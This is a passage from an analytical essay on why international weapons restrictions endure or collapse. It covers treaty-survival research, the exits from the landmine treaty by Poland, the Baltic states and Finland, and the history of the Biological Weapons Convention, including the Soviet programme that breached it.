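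Military usefulness explains more of why some bans last. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states have restricted weapons such as bullets that leave glass in the body when they did not consider them uniquely effective. An army without these bullets can still disable the same soldiers with ordinary ones, but a navy that gives up surprise attacks on merchant ships loses much of the value of having submarines.

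Clear lines also help explain the gap. Most of the rules protecting combatants ban a weapon or a type of ammunition outright. Four of the eight rules protecting civilians let armies keep the weapon but limited how or where they could use it. Three of those four failed, and the fourth, on incendiary weapons, had mixed success. The other four aimed at complete bans. One never came into force and another was temporary, while the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did much better. Some of the partial rules were also hard to follow even for a navy that wanted to, because a submarine that surfaces to warn a merchant ship loses its main protection.

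The political scientist James Morrow found a similar pattern in separate data. He divided interstate wars from 1899 to 1991 into pairs of opposing states and coded how well each side followed the laws of war on nine issues, according to *Gaming the Laws of War* in the New Rambler Review. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) reports that states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons but generally broke the limits on attacking civilians. The rules on prisoners worked in some wars and failed in others.

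In *Assessing Variation across Issues* (2014), Morrow explains part of the variation in compliance by how easily individuals can break the rules, and reports that compliance is better where they have less scope to do so. A soldier can shoot a villager with the rifle he already carries, and his government may never hear about it. A gas attack needs special shells, trained crews and usually an order from above. A government that wants to obey a ban on gas can therefore make its army obey, and the enemy can be fairly sure that any attack was deliberate.

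This also supports the mutual-security view. Retaliation works best when each side can tell whether a violation was the other's policy or a crime by a few soldiers, and that is easier with gas than with the killing of civilians.

### How the restrictions ended

Humanitarian and stability restrictions have similar totals, but they ended in very different ways. Of the six humanitarian restrictions that failed, three collapsed in the world wars: the ban on gas shells, the ban on bombing undefended cities and the rules for submarines. The 1980 rules on landmines also failed in wartime, mostly in civil wars. Of the other two, the balloon ban lost the support of several major powers when it came up for renewal, and governments never ratified the ban on submarines.

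Morrow would expect the first large war to do most of the damage to a restriction. According to New Rambler Review, he argues that first violations tend to come early in a war, and that the winning side is more likely to commit late ones.

The stability treaties ended more slowly and more openly. Counting from signature, the naval treaty lasted almost 15 years, the ABM treaty 30, the INF treaty nearly 32 and the CFE treaty 33, although Russia had stopped taking part in the CFE treaty after 17. Governments ended all four by formal notice, though alleged violations had strained the INF treaty for years. The series of agreements that includes New START lasted more than half a century because each led to another, until the last expired.

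Morrow distinguishes two ways law can fail. A party may openly reject the rule, or the rule may give the parties too little reason to obey it. The stability treaties mostly failed in the first way and the humanitarian rules in the second. A party that formally withdraws at least warns the other side. Both the ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, whereas German troops gave no notice before releasing chlorine at Ypres.

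Humanitarian rules, however, have recovered better from failure. Governments followed the failed ban on gas shells with the Geneva Protocol, and the weak landmine rules with a complete ban. Nobody has yet replaced the ABM, INF or CFE treaties.

### Problems with the count

The table comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, so the same person, or at most a small team, judged both the motives and the outcomes. Someone who already knows that a treaty collapsed may describe its purpose differently. Some of the motives are also debatable, such as Scharre and Lamberth's coding of the Geneva Protocol as purely humanitarian, although many of its members kept the right to retaliate with gas. A fairer procedure would have one group code the motives from documents written at the time and another group code the outcomes without seeing the motives.

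A verdict of failure also means different things in different rows. Most of the failed humanitarian rules were violated, while most of the failed stability agreements legally ended. The 1936 submarine rules and the 1907 rule on undefended towns are still law, and the 1980 landmine rules survive in amended form. The humanitarian group would be well ahead if the verdicts considered only whether a rule remained in legal force, and the ABM treaty's 30 years might count as a success if they considered only compliance.

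The rows are also not independent. Six of the twelve restrictions protecting combatants concern poison, gas or germs, so the group's good record partly reflects one old tradition. The Outer Space Treaty fills two rows, one for weapons in orbit and one for the moon, but five American and Russian agreements on nuclear forces share a single row. Splitting that row into five would raise the stability total from 5 endings in 14 rows to 9 in 18, because none of those agreements is now in force.

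The most serious problem may be that the table mixes rules on use with rules on possession. Fourteen of the 20 humanitarian restrictions cover only the use of a weapon, while all 14 stability restrictions limit what states may build, own, deploy or spread. Comparing motives in this table therefore largely means comparing rules for wartime with rules for peacetime. Only six humanitarian restrictions go beyond use, and one of them failed, the submarine ban that never came into force. This record favors humanitarian motives, though three of the other five restrictions date from 1993 or later, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

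Restrictions still in force have no observed end, so the result also depends on the date of the count. In 2001 the ABM, INF and CFE treaties and the agreements on nuclear forces had not yet ended. Only one of the 14 stability restrictions had ended, while six of the 19 humanitarian restrictions in existence by then had failed. A researcher writing that year would have concluded that mutual security was clearly the better basis for a ban. By 2026 the stability restrictions had lost that lead, and the blinding-laser and cluster-munition bans are still younger than the INF treaty was when it ended.

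The verdicts have also become outdated since 2022. New START is the clearest example. Another is the landmine treaty, which the table lists as "generally successful, with some exceptions", but several European states have since left it.

The table has no column for military usefulness, so the selection problem applies to every comparison in it, including the one between soldiers and civilians.

### Studies of how long agreements last

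Other researchers have studied the survival of agreements more formally, though none has directly compared stigma with mutual security. Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) is the closest to the stability cases. It covers 22 agreements between rivals since the First World War and leaves out humanitarian treaties. Lippert judges each agreement by how long it lasted, whether states still carry it out, and whether its parties went to war and why. By these measures, thirteen succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed.

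Lippert uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. One combination that tends to go with failure is a rivalry between great powers together with limits on each country's total forces. Eight of the 22 agreements had both, and only two of those fully succeeded. These were the settlements imposed after the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German reunification, neither of which was a typical bargain between equal rivals. Of the other 14 agreements, 11 fully succeeded. Many of these only kept weapons or troops out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic.

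The same division appears among Scharre and Lamberth's 14 stability restrictions. Five limited or banned major weapons that rival powers already had or were building: the naval treaties, the ABM, INF and CFE treaties, and the agreements on nuclear forces. All five have ended. The other nine, which mostly keep weapons out of certain places or stop them from spreading to more countries, have not. Limits on a rival's existing forces may be the hardest kind to maintain, whatever reason governments give for them.

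Lippert also finds that great-power agreements are more likely to fail when no outside body, such as the UN, helps carry them out. But an outside body does not guarantee success. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had the same combination of conditions, and only the one on Ukraine failed. Lippert suggests that Russia cared more about Ukraine than about the other two, a factor the method did not include.

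Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, applies the same method to 29 arms control agreements to find which features are associated with lasting more than 24 years. Agreements that lasted this long tended to include at least one nuclear-armed state, and many had a body for settling disputes. A lack of verification was also associated with long life. Budlong does not claim that inspections shorten treaties, and a simpler explanation is that agreements with and without verification differ in kind. Those without it include voluntary groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls and give up relatively little. Most of those with it are treaties between Washington and Moscow, which each had strong reasons to suspect the other of cheating.

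The thesis's measure of how long agreements last also has two problems. It treats an agreement as still in force if another one replaced it, so the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles, which was meant to last five years, counts as long-lasting. By contrast, the seven agreements that did not fit the pattern had all taken effect in 1997 or later, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. Budlong acknowledges both problems and suggests that later researchers use a method that handles time better.

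In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko applies such a method to 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Some were treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but most were executive agreements, which a president can conclude without that vote. By the close of the study, a fifth of the agreements had ended, after an average of 7.3 years. That average doesn't show how long a typical agreement lasts, because it leaves out the four-fifths that were still in force. Statisticians call those cases *right-censored*, meaning that the researcher knows how long they have lasted so far but not when they will end.

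Survival analysis deals with this by estimating the *hazard rate*, which is roughly the chance that an agreement will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. In the model Nyarko uses, the hazard for agreement i in year t is

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × e^(x_i β)

Here h_0(t) is a baseline that all the agreements share, x_i stands for the features of agreement i, such as its subject and legal form, and β measures how much each feature matters. Agreements still in force count as having survived every year so far, with no assumption about when they will end.

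Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement had a 15 percent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty, and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. Nyarko suggests that winning over the Senate takes effort, so a president who tries is probably serious about the commitment. In support of this, the gap was slightly wider when the president had less support in the Senate, with treaties ending at about 27 percent of the rate of executive agreements, compared with 31 percent when support was stronger. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, and presidents may also choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to last.

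This finding need not conflict with Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status has little effect on whether states restrain themselves, because the two studies measure different things. Nyarko measures how long agreements on subjects from defence to taxation and extradition stay on the State Department's list. A treaty can stay on that list for decades without restraining anyone in a war.

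## Landmines and the return of military need

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a fair test of whether the stigma against landmines could withstand military need. Campaigners had spent thirty years stigmatizing anti-personnel mines, but some of the states that had renounced them began to want them back, and five have since left the treaty that bans them.

### From military value to civilian harm

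An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when someone steps on or touches it. Armies lay these mines to protect positions and slow infantry, and until the 1990s governments mostly discussed them as ordinary military equipment. International rules agreed in 1980 let armies keep using mines if they took some precautions to protect civilians.

In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Several of them treated the injured or cleared mines in countries such as Cambodia. They talked less about battles than about the years afterwards, when farmers were still losing their legs. This made surgeons' knowledge of who stepped on mines ten years later count for more than officers' knowledge of how many mines it took to hold a ridge.

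The ICRC also challenged the military case for anti-personnel mines. In 1996 it published a study of 26 conflicts by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who found none in which the mines had played a major part in the outcome. This helped the campaign, but it complicates the stigma view. If a government gave up its mines partly out of shame and partly because an expert thought they hardly mattered, it could change its mind after a later war.

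In the UN talks of the mid-1990s, every state had a veto, and the heaviest users of mines would accept only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada worked with the campaigners and a group of small and middle powers, and deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, and 122 countries signed the treaty that December. Because Canada had not waited for the objectors, the treaty was strict and was completed quickly, but several countries with very large stocks of mines stayed outside it.

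### What the Ottawa Convention covers

Each party to the Mine Ban Treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its mined land. The treaty allows no reservations, so a party cannot claim a right to use mines against an enemy that lays them, as many parties to the Geneva Protocol did with gas. A party must therefore keep the ban even when its enemy lays mines, so fear of retaliation in kind can hardly be the legal basis for its restraint.

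The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, or charges such as the Claymore when a soldier sets them off by command. Parties may keep some mines for training. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual report, counted 62 parties that did so, with Finland and Bangladesh each keeping more than 12,000. The treaty has no permanent inspectors. Parties report on themselves, and the ICBL's researchers check what they can.

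The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined the treaty. Landmine Monitor reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for doing so, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still have mines left. Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

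US conduct is better evidence for stigma, because the treaty did not bind the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, transferred none until 2024 and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. *Global Rift* goes too far in making a similar claim about the other major holdouts. India and Pakistan mined their border during a crisis in 2001–02, and Ukraine says Russia has used these mines extensively since 2014.

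Casualty figures are a poor measure of the treaty's strength. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the treaty. Casualties in Syria rose largely because civilians were returning to land that was still mined.

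### Five exits

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern flank. They also promised to comply with international humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

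| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 2025 | February 2026 |

Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five governments cited Russia's war, which had also given them a military example. In a policy brief for ICDS, an Estonian think tank, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers describe the fortified line that Russia built across southern Ukraine after its retreats in 2022. The line ran for more than 800 kilometres, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields, and played a significant role in stopping Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A small army with a long, flat border to defend could easily conclude that minefields would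 help it stop an invasion.

However, Delval and Rogers are writing about landmines of every kind, and the Ottawa Convention allows anti-vehicle mines. Anti-personnel mines do strengthen a minefield, because they make anti-vehicle mines more dangerous to clear by hand. The Russian line shows that minefields work, but it is much weaker evidence of what an army loses by leaving out anti-personnel mines. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations still denied that anti-personnel mines had any military value that could outweigh the harm they cause.

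The threat from Russia does not fully explain the timing either. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, but the ministers waited until 2025. Liang points out that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. For a small country next to Russia, American help was a substitute for many weapons, including mines, and that help had begun to look less reliable. The timing therefore fits the usefulness view well. A supporter of the stigma view could reply that shame may have caused the three-year delay.

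### The six-month rule

The governments also had a legal reason to leave early. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a party must give six months' notice and explain its reasons in full. If it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over.

If Estonia had waited until an attack looked likely, it might have given notice in March and been invaded in July. Its six months' notice would have ended in September, but the landmine treaty would have bound it until the war was over. The old treaties on missiles and missile defence also required six months' notice, but being at war did not delay a party's withdrawal from them.

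The clause is meant to stop states from leaving when they would most want to use mines. But it also gives a nervous government a reason to leave while it is still at peace, before it knows whether it will need them. Delval and Rogers think that Ukraine's legal difficulties help explain why the five left when they did. The clause may therefore have made the ban end sooner, at least for the states most afraid of a war.

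### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 and cannot legally leave while it is fighting. Instead, in July 2025, it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the war "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to a general rule of treaty law that sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. They find the argument hard to sustain because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war.

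The other parties rejected it too. In the final report of their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They did not expel Ukraine or impose any penalty.

Ukraine had been moving away from the ban for some time. In 2022 Human Rights Watch accused it of scattering mines by rocket. In November 2024 Ukraine repeated its promise to destroy its remaining Soviet-era mines, about 4.3 million, and in the same month it received its first delivery of American mines. Landmine Monitor found growing signs in 2025 that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines but could not determine the scale. The 2026 edition lists Ukraine among the states that used them, along with Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

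Article 20 has thus kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but has not stopped it from using mines. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has produced "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". People who hold the mutual-security view would have predicted this complaint, because a rule that binds only the defender leaves it worse off, however shameful the weapon is.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

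The landmine ban inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. Many of the small bombs they scatter fail to explode immediately and then act much like mines. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of its invasion. Ukraine has also used them, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

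Lithuania left that convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. The next day the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland was considering leaving as well, although Poland had never joined. The ministers' statement on landmines followed eleven days later. The order of events suggests that one exit made the next easier, but all these governments were responding to the same threat and might have acted anyway. In August 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) listed new threats of cluster munition procurement among the year's setbacks.

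### American policy

American policy on landmines has changed more with elections than with wars. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts that Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014 and Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, which suggests that military need did not decide the matter. Biden then made an exception in late 2024 and sent mines to Ukraine.

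Trump's administration reversed the policy again in December 2025. In a Pentagon memo (Department of War, 2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" for troops who may be outnumbered. The interim policy sets no geographic limits and lets regional commanders decide when to use mines. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days.

Even this policy limits American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that makes them inert if that fails. In effect, Hegseth accepts the campaigners' complaint about mines that last for decades but denies that it applies to modern ones. Ordnance experts doubt this and warn that such mines often fail to switch off, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In the same article, the former senator Patrick Leahy objects that mines do not belong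 in "the arsenal of civilized nations", the same appeal to status that Price found in the early rules against gas. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says the United States faces no threat for which mines are useful on balance.

In March 2026, photographs from southern Iran appeared to show American mines scattered across a residential area, which would be the first such use in more than two decades (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*, 2026). Experts identified them as anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not cover. The system that drops them can also carry anti-personnel mines. In April, Human Rights Watch asked Secretary Hegseth whether it had carried any in Iran (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026), but the photographs do not establish that it had.

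### How many stayed, and which ones

Supporters of the treaty emphasise how few states have left. By December 2026, five of its 166 parties had withdrawn and Lebanon had joined, bringing the total to 162. About 97 percent of the parties stayed through the worst war in Europe for eighty years.

That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because most parties, such as Portugal and Fiji, had no new reason to want mines and gave up very little by staying. The better comparison is among states whose need for mines increased, and there the result is almost the reverse. All six NATO members with a land border with Russia belonged to the treaty in 2024, and five have since left. Only Norway, whose border is short and lies in the far north, has stayed. Ukraine, which Russia invaded, is using mines in breach of the treaty.

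People who think the stigma gave way can also point out that the governments met little resistance at home. Finland's parliament approved leaving the mine ban treaty by 157 votes to 18. If most voters had thought of mines as they think of nerve gas, more members would probably have been afraid to vote to leave.

The stigma may have been weaker in these countries from the beginning. None of the five was a full member when the treaty entered into force in 1999. The Baltic states joined around the time they entered NATO and the EU, and perhaps wanted to show that they belonged among Western democracies. Finland did not join until 2012, partly because its army wanted replacements for its mines first. Price's theory allows for this, since in his account a taboo takes decades to form. But anyone defending the theory this way has to say in advance how old a stigma must be before it should hold.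 Otherwise, any exit could be explained by saying the stigma was too young.

Lebanon joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an invasion. Its southern neighbour, Israel, is not a party, so at least one government has accepted the ban when it had an obvious military reason to refuse. Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* contrasts Lebanon's choice with that of the European states. The organisation's head, Raymond Johansen, says Lebanon knows better than most what mines do to civilians. Still, Lebanon's army has mostly stayed out of the fighting with Israel, so it may have given up less than Finland's army would have by staying in the treaty.

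Cambodia and Thailand, both parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, fought over their border in 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, and Cambodia denied it. Like Syria's denials that it used gas, Cambodia's denial is weak evidence that the ban restrained anyone.

The usefulness view and the mutual-security view both predict the five exits, but the exits slightly favour the usefulness view. Russia already had the mines when all five states joined, so their membership never depended on Russian restraint. Between joining and leaving, the states changed their views of how likely a war was and how much help they would get if one came.

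### Is this a dispute about validity?

The five governments did not claim that mines were harmless or that the treaty had been a mistake from the start. Estonia referred to "exceptional circumstances" in its notice of withdrawal, so the dispute seems to be about whether the ban should apply in such circumstances.

But the treaty's drafters deliberately left out any exception for such circumstances. A government that says mines are acceptable when a dangerous neighbour threatens to invade is rejecting the words "under any circumstances", which are the main difference between the ban and the weaker rules before it. Latvia has also promised to use mines lawfully. Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the ICBL, asked how it could keep its promise to protect civilians while using a weapon that cannot tell them from soldiers. If Latvia is right that it can, then much of the moral case for a total ban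 is wrong.

The exits are therefore best described as a limited dispute over the ban's validity. The five governments deny that the ban should be absolute for states in their position, but they still accept that armies should spare civilians. Ukraine's case began as a claim about how the treaty applies in one war, but because the treaty is about war, that claim comes close to challenging the ban's validity too.

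By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, much depends on how other states respond to the withdrawals. At the December meeting the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, the treaty's original sponsor, also regretted the exits but blamed Russia for them. Canada leads the NATO force in Latvia, and would find it hard to shame a government whose territory its soldiers are helping to defend. Stigma depends on someone being willing to condemn the exits, and the states best placed to do so are allies of the countries leaving.

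### What later conduct would show

Since leaving the treaty, several of the five have moved quickly towards production. Finland plans to make a million mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*), roughly the number it destroyed after joining. Poland has been consulting manufacturers, and a company in Bydgoszcz hopes to make millions of mines (Geekweek Interia, *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*). Lithuania also has production plans. Campaigners have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases (Perttula, 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*).

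The Baltic states intend to keep their mines in storage and lay them only if fighting begins, according to Delval and Rogers. The table lists later events that would help to show whether the stigma has broken down in general or only along Russia's border.

| Later conduct | Expected if the stigma has given way | Expected if it weakened only near Russia | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
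| Exits elsewhere | States with milder threats leave too | Few or none leave | No further exits have taken effect |
| Use by the five | They lay mines in peacetime | They lay mines only if attacked, and record where | No reported use |
| Type of mine | Cheap mines that stay live for years | Mines that switch themselves off | Governments are still planning purchases |
| Sales abroad | The new factories look for foreign buyers | Production stays at home | Production is at an early stage |
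| Ukraine after the war | It keeps its stocks and leaves | It destroys its stocks and clears its land | Too early to judge |

Withdrawals by states far from Russia would be the most revealing. If such a state left the treaty because its neighbours were making mines again, the damage to the ban would have spread beyond the cases that an invasion can explain.

The five states might also rejoin after the Russian threat recedes. Campaigners would welcome that as a recovery of the norm, but it would be weak evidence that stigma sustains bans, because by then these states could again do without mines. Norway is a better test, since it too borders Russia and has so far kept the ban. If it still keeps the ban after its own generals ask for mines, that would be good evidence that stigma can outweigh military need.

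## Biological weapons, banned for both reasons and without inspections

Parties to the landmine treaty promised to give up mines whatever their enemies did, so the recent exits mostly tested the strength of stigma. The ban on biological weapons, which use disease or natural poisons, has had both a moral and a strategic justification from the start. If two reasons support a ban better than one, this ban should have done very well, and in some ways it has. It has been in force since 1975, no party has withdrawn, and no government says it wants the weapons. But the Soviet Union, which helped negotiate the ban, secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it until the Soviet state collapsed.

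### Why the United States gave them up

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and still had stocks of them in the 1960s. In 1969 Richard Nixon's new administration spent six months reviewing the programme. On 25 November, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, Nixon announced that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

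Nixon's exact reasons for renouncing biological weapons are still somewhat unclear. The official review found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The country's nuclear arsenal was also an obvious substitute. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying in private that if anyone used germs on the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons.

Jonathan Tucker, who studied the decision for many years, did not think the weapons were useless. In a book review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, he points out that secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. He finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which hostile countries could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon meant to mislead other governments when he implied that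 the weapons were not worth the effort. If Tucker is right, American officials in 1969 had a motive for making the weapons sound useless, so their statements are weaker evidence for the usefulness view.

This fear of cheap weapons is a strategic reason for a ban, but it has little to do with reciprocity. A country with nuclear weapons benefits if nobody else can get something nearly as destructive for much less money, whatever its main rival does. In Maurer's terms, Nixon was seeking advantage at least as much as stability.

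Tucker also thinks the Vietnam War contributed. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for spraying Agent Orange and other herbicides, and renouncing germ warfare gave Nixon something to offer them. He did not want to give up herbicides or tear gas. Two weeks before the announcement, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) said that officials must keep the "important distinctions" between chemical and biological weapons clearly in mind, even in public discussion. Moral pressure therefore helped to end the biological programme, but much of that pressure came from anger about chemical herbicides.

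### Meselson's argument

Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, probably did more than any other outsider to bring about the decision. In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he says that the US arms control agency hired him for a summer in the early 1960s to work on nuclear weapons. He knew nothing about them and asked to study biological weapons instead. At Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, he saw a seven-storey building with false windows and asked what it was for. His guide said that they made anthrax there because biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

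Meselson soon decided that the low cost of biological weapons was a reason for the United States to stop developing them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it should want weapons of mass destruction to be as expensive as possible. By developing a cheap one, it was doing its enemies' research for them. He expected this argument to persuade any thoughtful person, and it does not depend on finding germ warfare disgusting.

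Meselson's own motives were more moral. He hated to see people pervert his science, and he worried that biological attacks could go on in secret for years, until nobody could tell war from peace. He used a strategic argument to win something he wanted largely on principle. This was roughly the reverse of the whaling campaign, in which activists made a moral case and some governments obeyed for commercial reasons.

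He reasoned that only the president could stop the programme, so he set out to change the advice the president would get. He briefed senior officials and studied the subject until he could beat the weapons developers in public debate. The managing editor of the *Washington Post* gave him the names of about thirty science journalists, and he contacted all of them. He also wrote short papers for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former neighbour at Harvard, giving the best case for and against each option.

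According to Meselson, none of the armed services wanted the weapons. The air force could not calculate how many planes it would need to kill a given number of people. Army officers worried about infecting their own soldiers and thought the weapons dishonourable, and the navy wanted to keep its ships clean. This is an advocate's recollection fifty years later, and it overstates the services' opposition, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued for keeping some of the programme. But it does suggest that officers' doubts about usefulness and their sense of honour both counted against the weapons, which makes it hard to say which mattered more.

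Nixon's announcement left out toxins, the poisons that living things produce. When a journalist asked about them, Kissinger replied, "What are toxins?" Some officials then proposed giving up toxins taken from bacteria or snakes but keeping any that chemists could make. Meselson answered that it would be confusing to renounce a poison or keep it depending on whether an organism or a chemist had made it. He also borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial: "How can the President renounce typhoid only to embrace Botulism?" Meselson heard from a friend, who had heard it from Kissinger, that this line convinced Nixon. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins. Stigma can influence a leader this way, through his wish not to look foolish, even though Nixon may not have cared much about toxins themselves.

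### A ban on possession without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty against making and keeping biological weapons, going further than the Geneva Protocol, which banned only their use. Nixon supported the idea. The Soviet Union at first wanted the same treaty to cover chemical weapons, but agreed in 1971 to leave them out. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. By late 2026 it had 189 parties, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

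Under Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering such agents or toxins. Article II requires parties to destroy what they have or convert it to peaceful purposes. The preamble calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

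The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but not to develop a weapon, so the parties never have to update a list of forbidden germs. But an inspector who found the bacterium would still have to work out why the laboratory had it. For this reason, the International Science Council (2025) argues that verification cannot give a simple yes or no, and should be a process of judging how well a state complies.

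The treaty has no inspectorate partly because it is hard to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union also refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. They were much stricter about gas. Meselson says that he and many others wanted the United States to keep its chemical weapons until it could be fairly sure the Soviet Union would give up its own. Soldiers who expect gas have to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows them down, so the only army with gas would have a real advantage. Chemical weapons were not fully banned for another two decades, but that ban came with inspectors. Western governments got the biological ban sooner because they thought they were giving up so little, and they left it with almost no protection against cheating.

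A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged annual reports on their biological activities, though many do not send one.

In the earlier model of two rivals, suppose that a violation stays hidden for n years. The cheater gets T in each of those years and P afterwards, so restraint holds only if

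R ≥ T(1 − dⁿ) + Pdⁿ, which means dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the original payoffs (R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1), the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if the victim takes two years to notice a violation. Seventeen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Russia's admission of violations in 1992. If the victim takes that long to notice (n = 17), d must be at least 0.96, so a government would have to care about next year almost as much as this one.

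### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. At about the time it signed the convention, its leaders decided to expand the work and created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons, alongside the defence ministry's own institutes. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, by most estimates. Civilian vaccine work was a good cover because the convention allowed it and it used much of the same equipment.

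In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city with a military biological site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at the site, and in 1984 formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Meselson looked into the Soviet explanation and for several years thought it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, and in 1994 they reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

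Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account from inside the Soviet programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev privately, in part because they wanted him to stay in power. In January 1991 Soviet officials let a British and American team visit four sites but denied that anyone there was working on weapons. Another senior manager, Ken Alibek, emigrated to the United States in 1992. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but Alibek has written that he and his colleagues assumed it still had a secret programme, and that he stopped believing this only after touring former American sites in December 1991.

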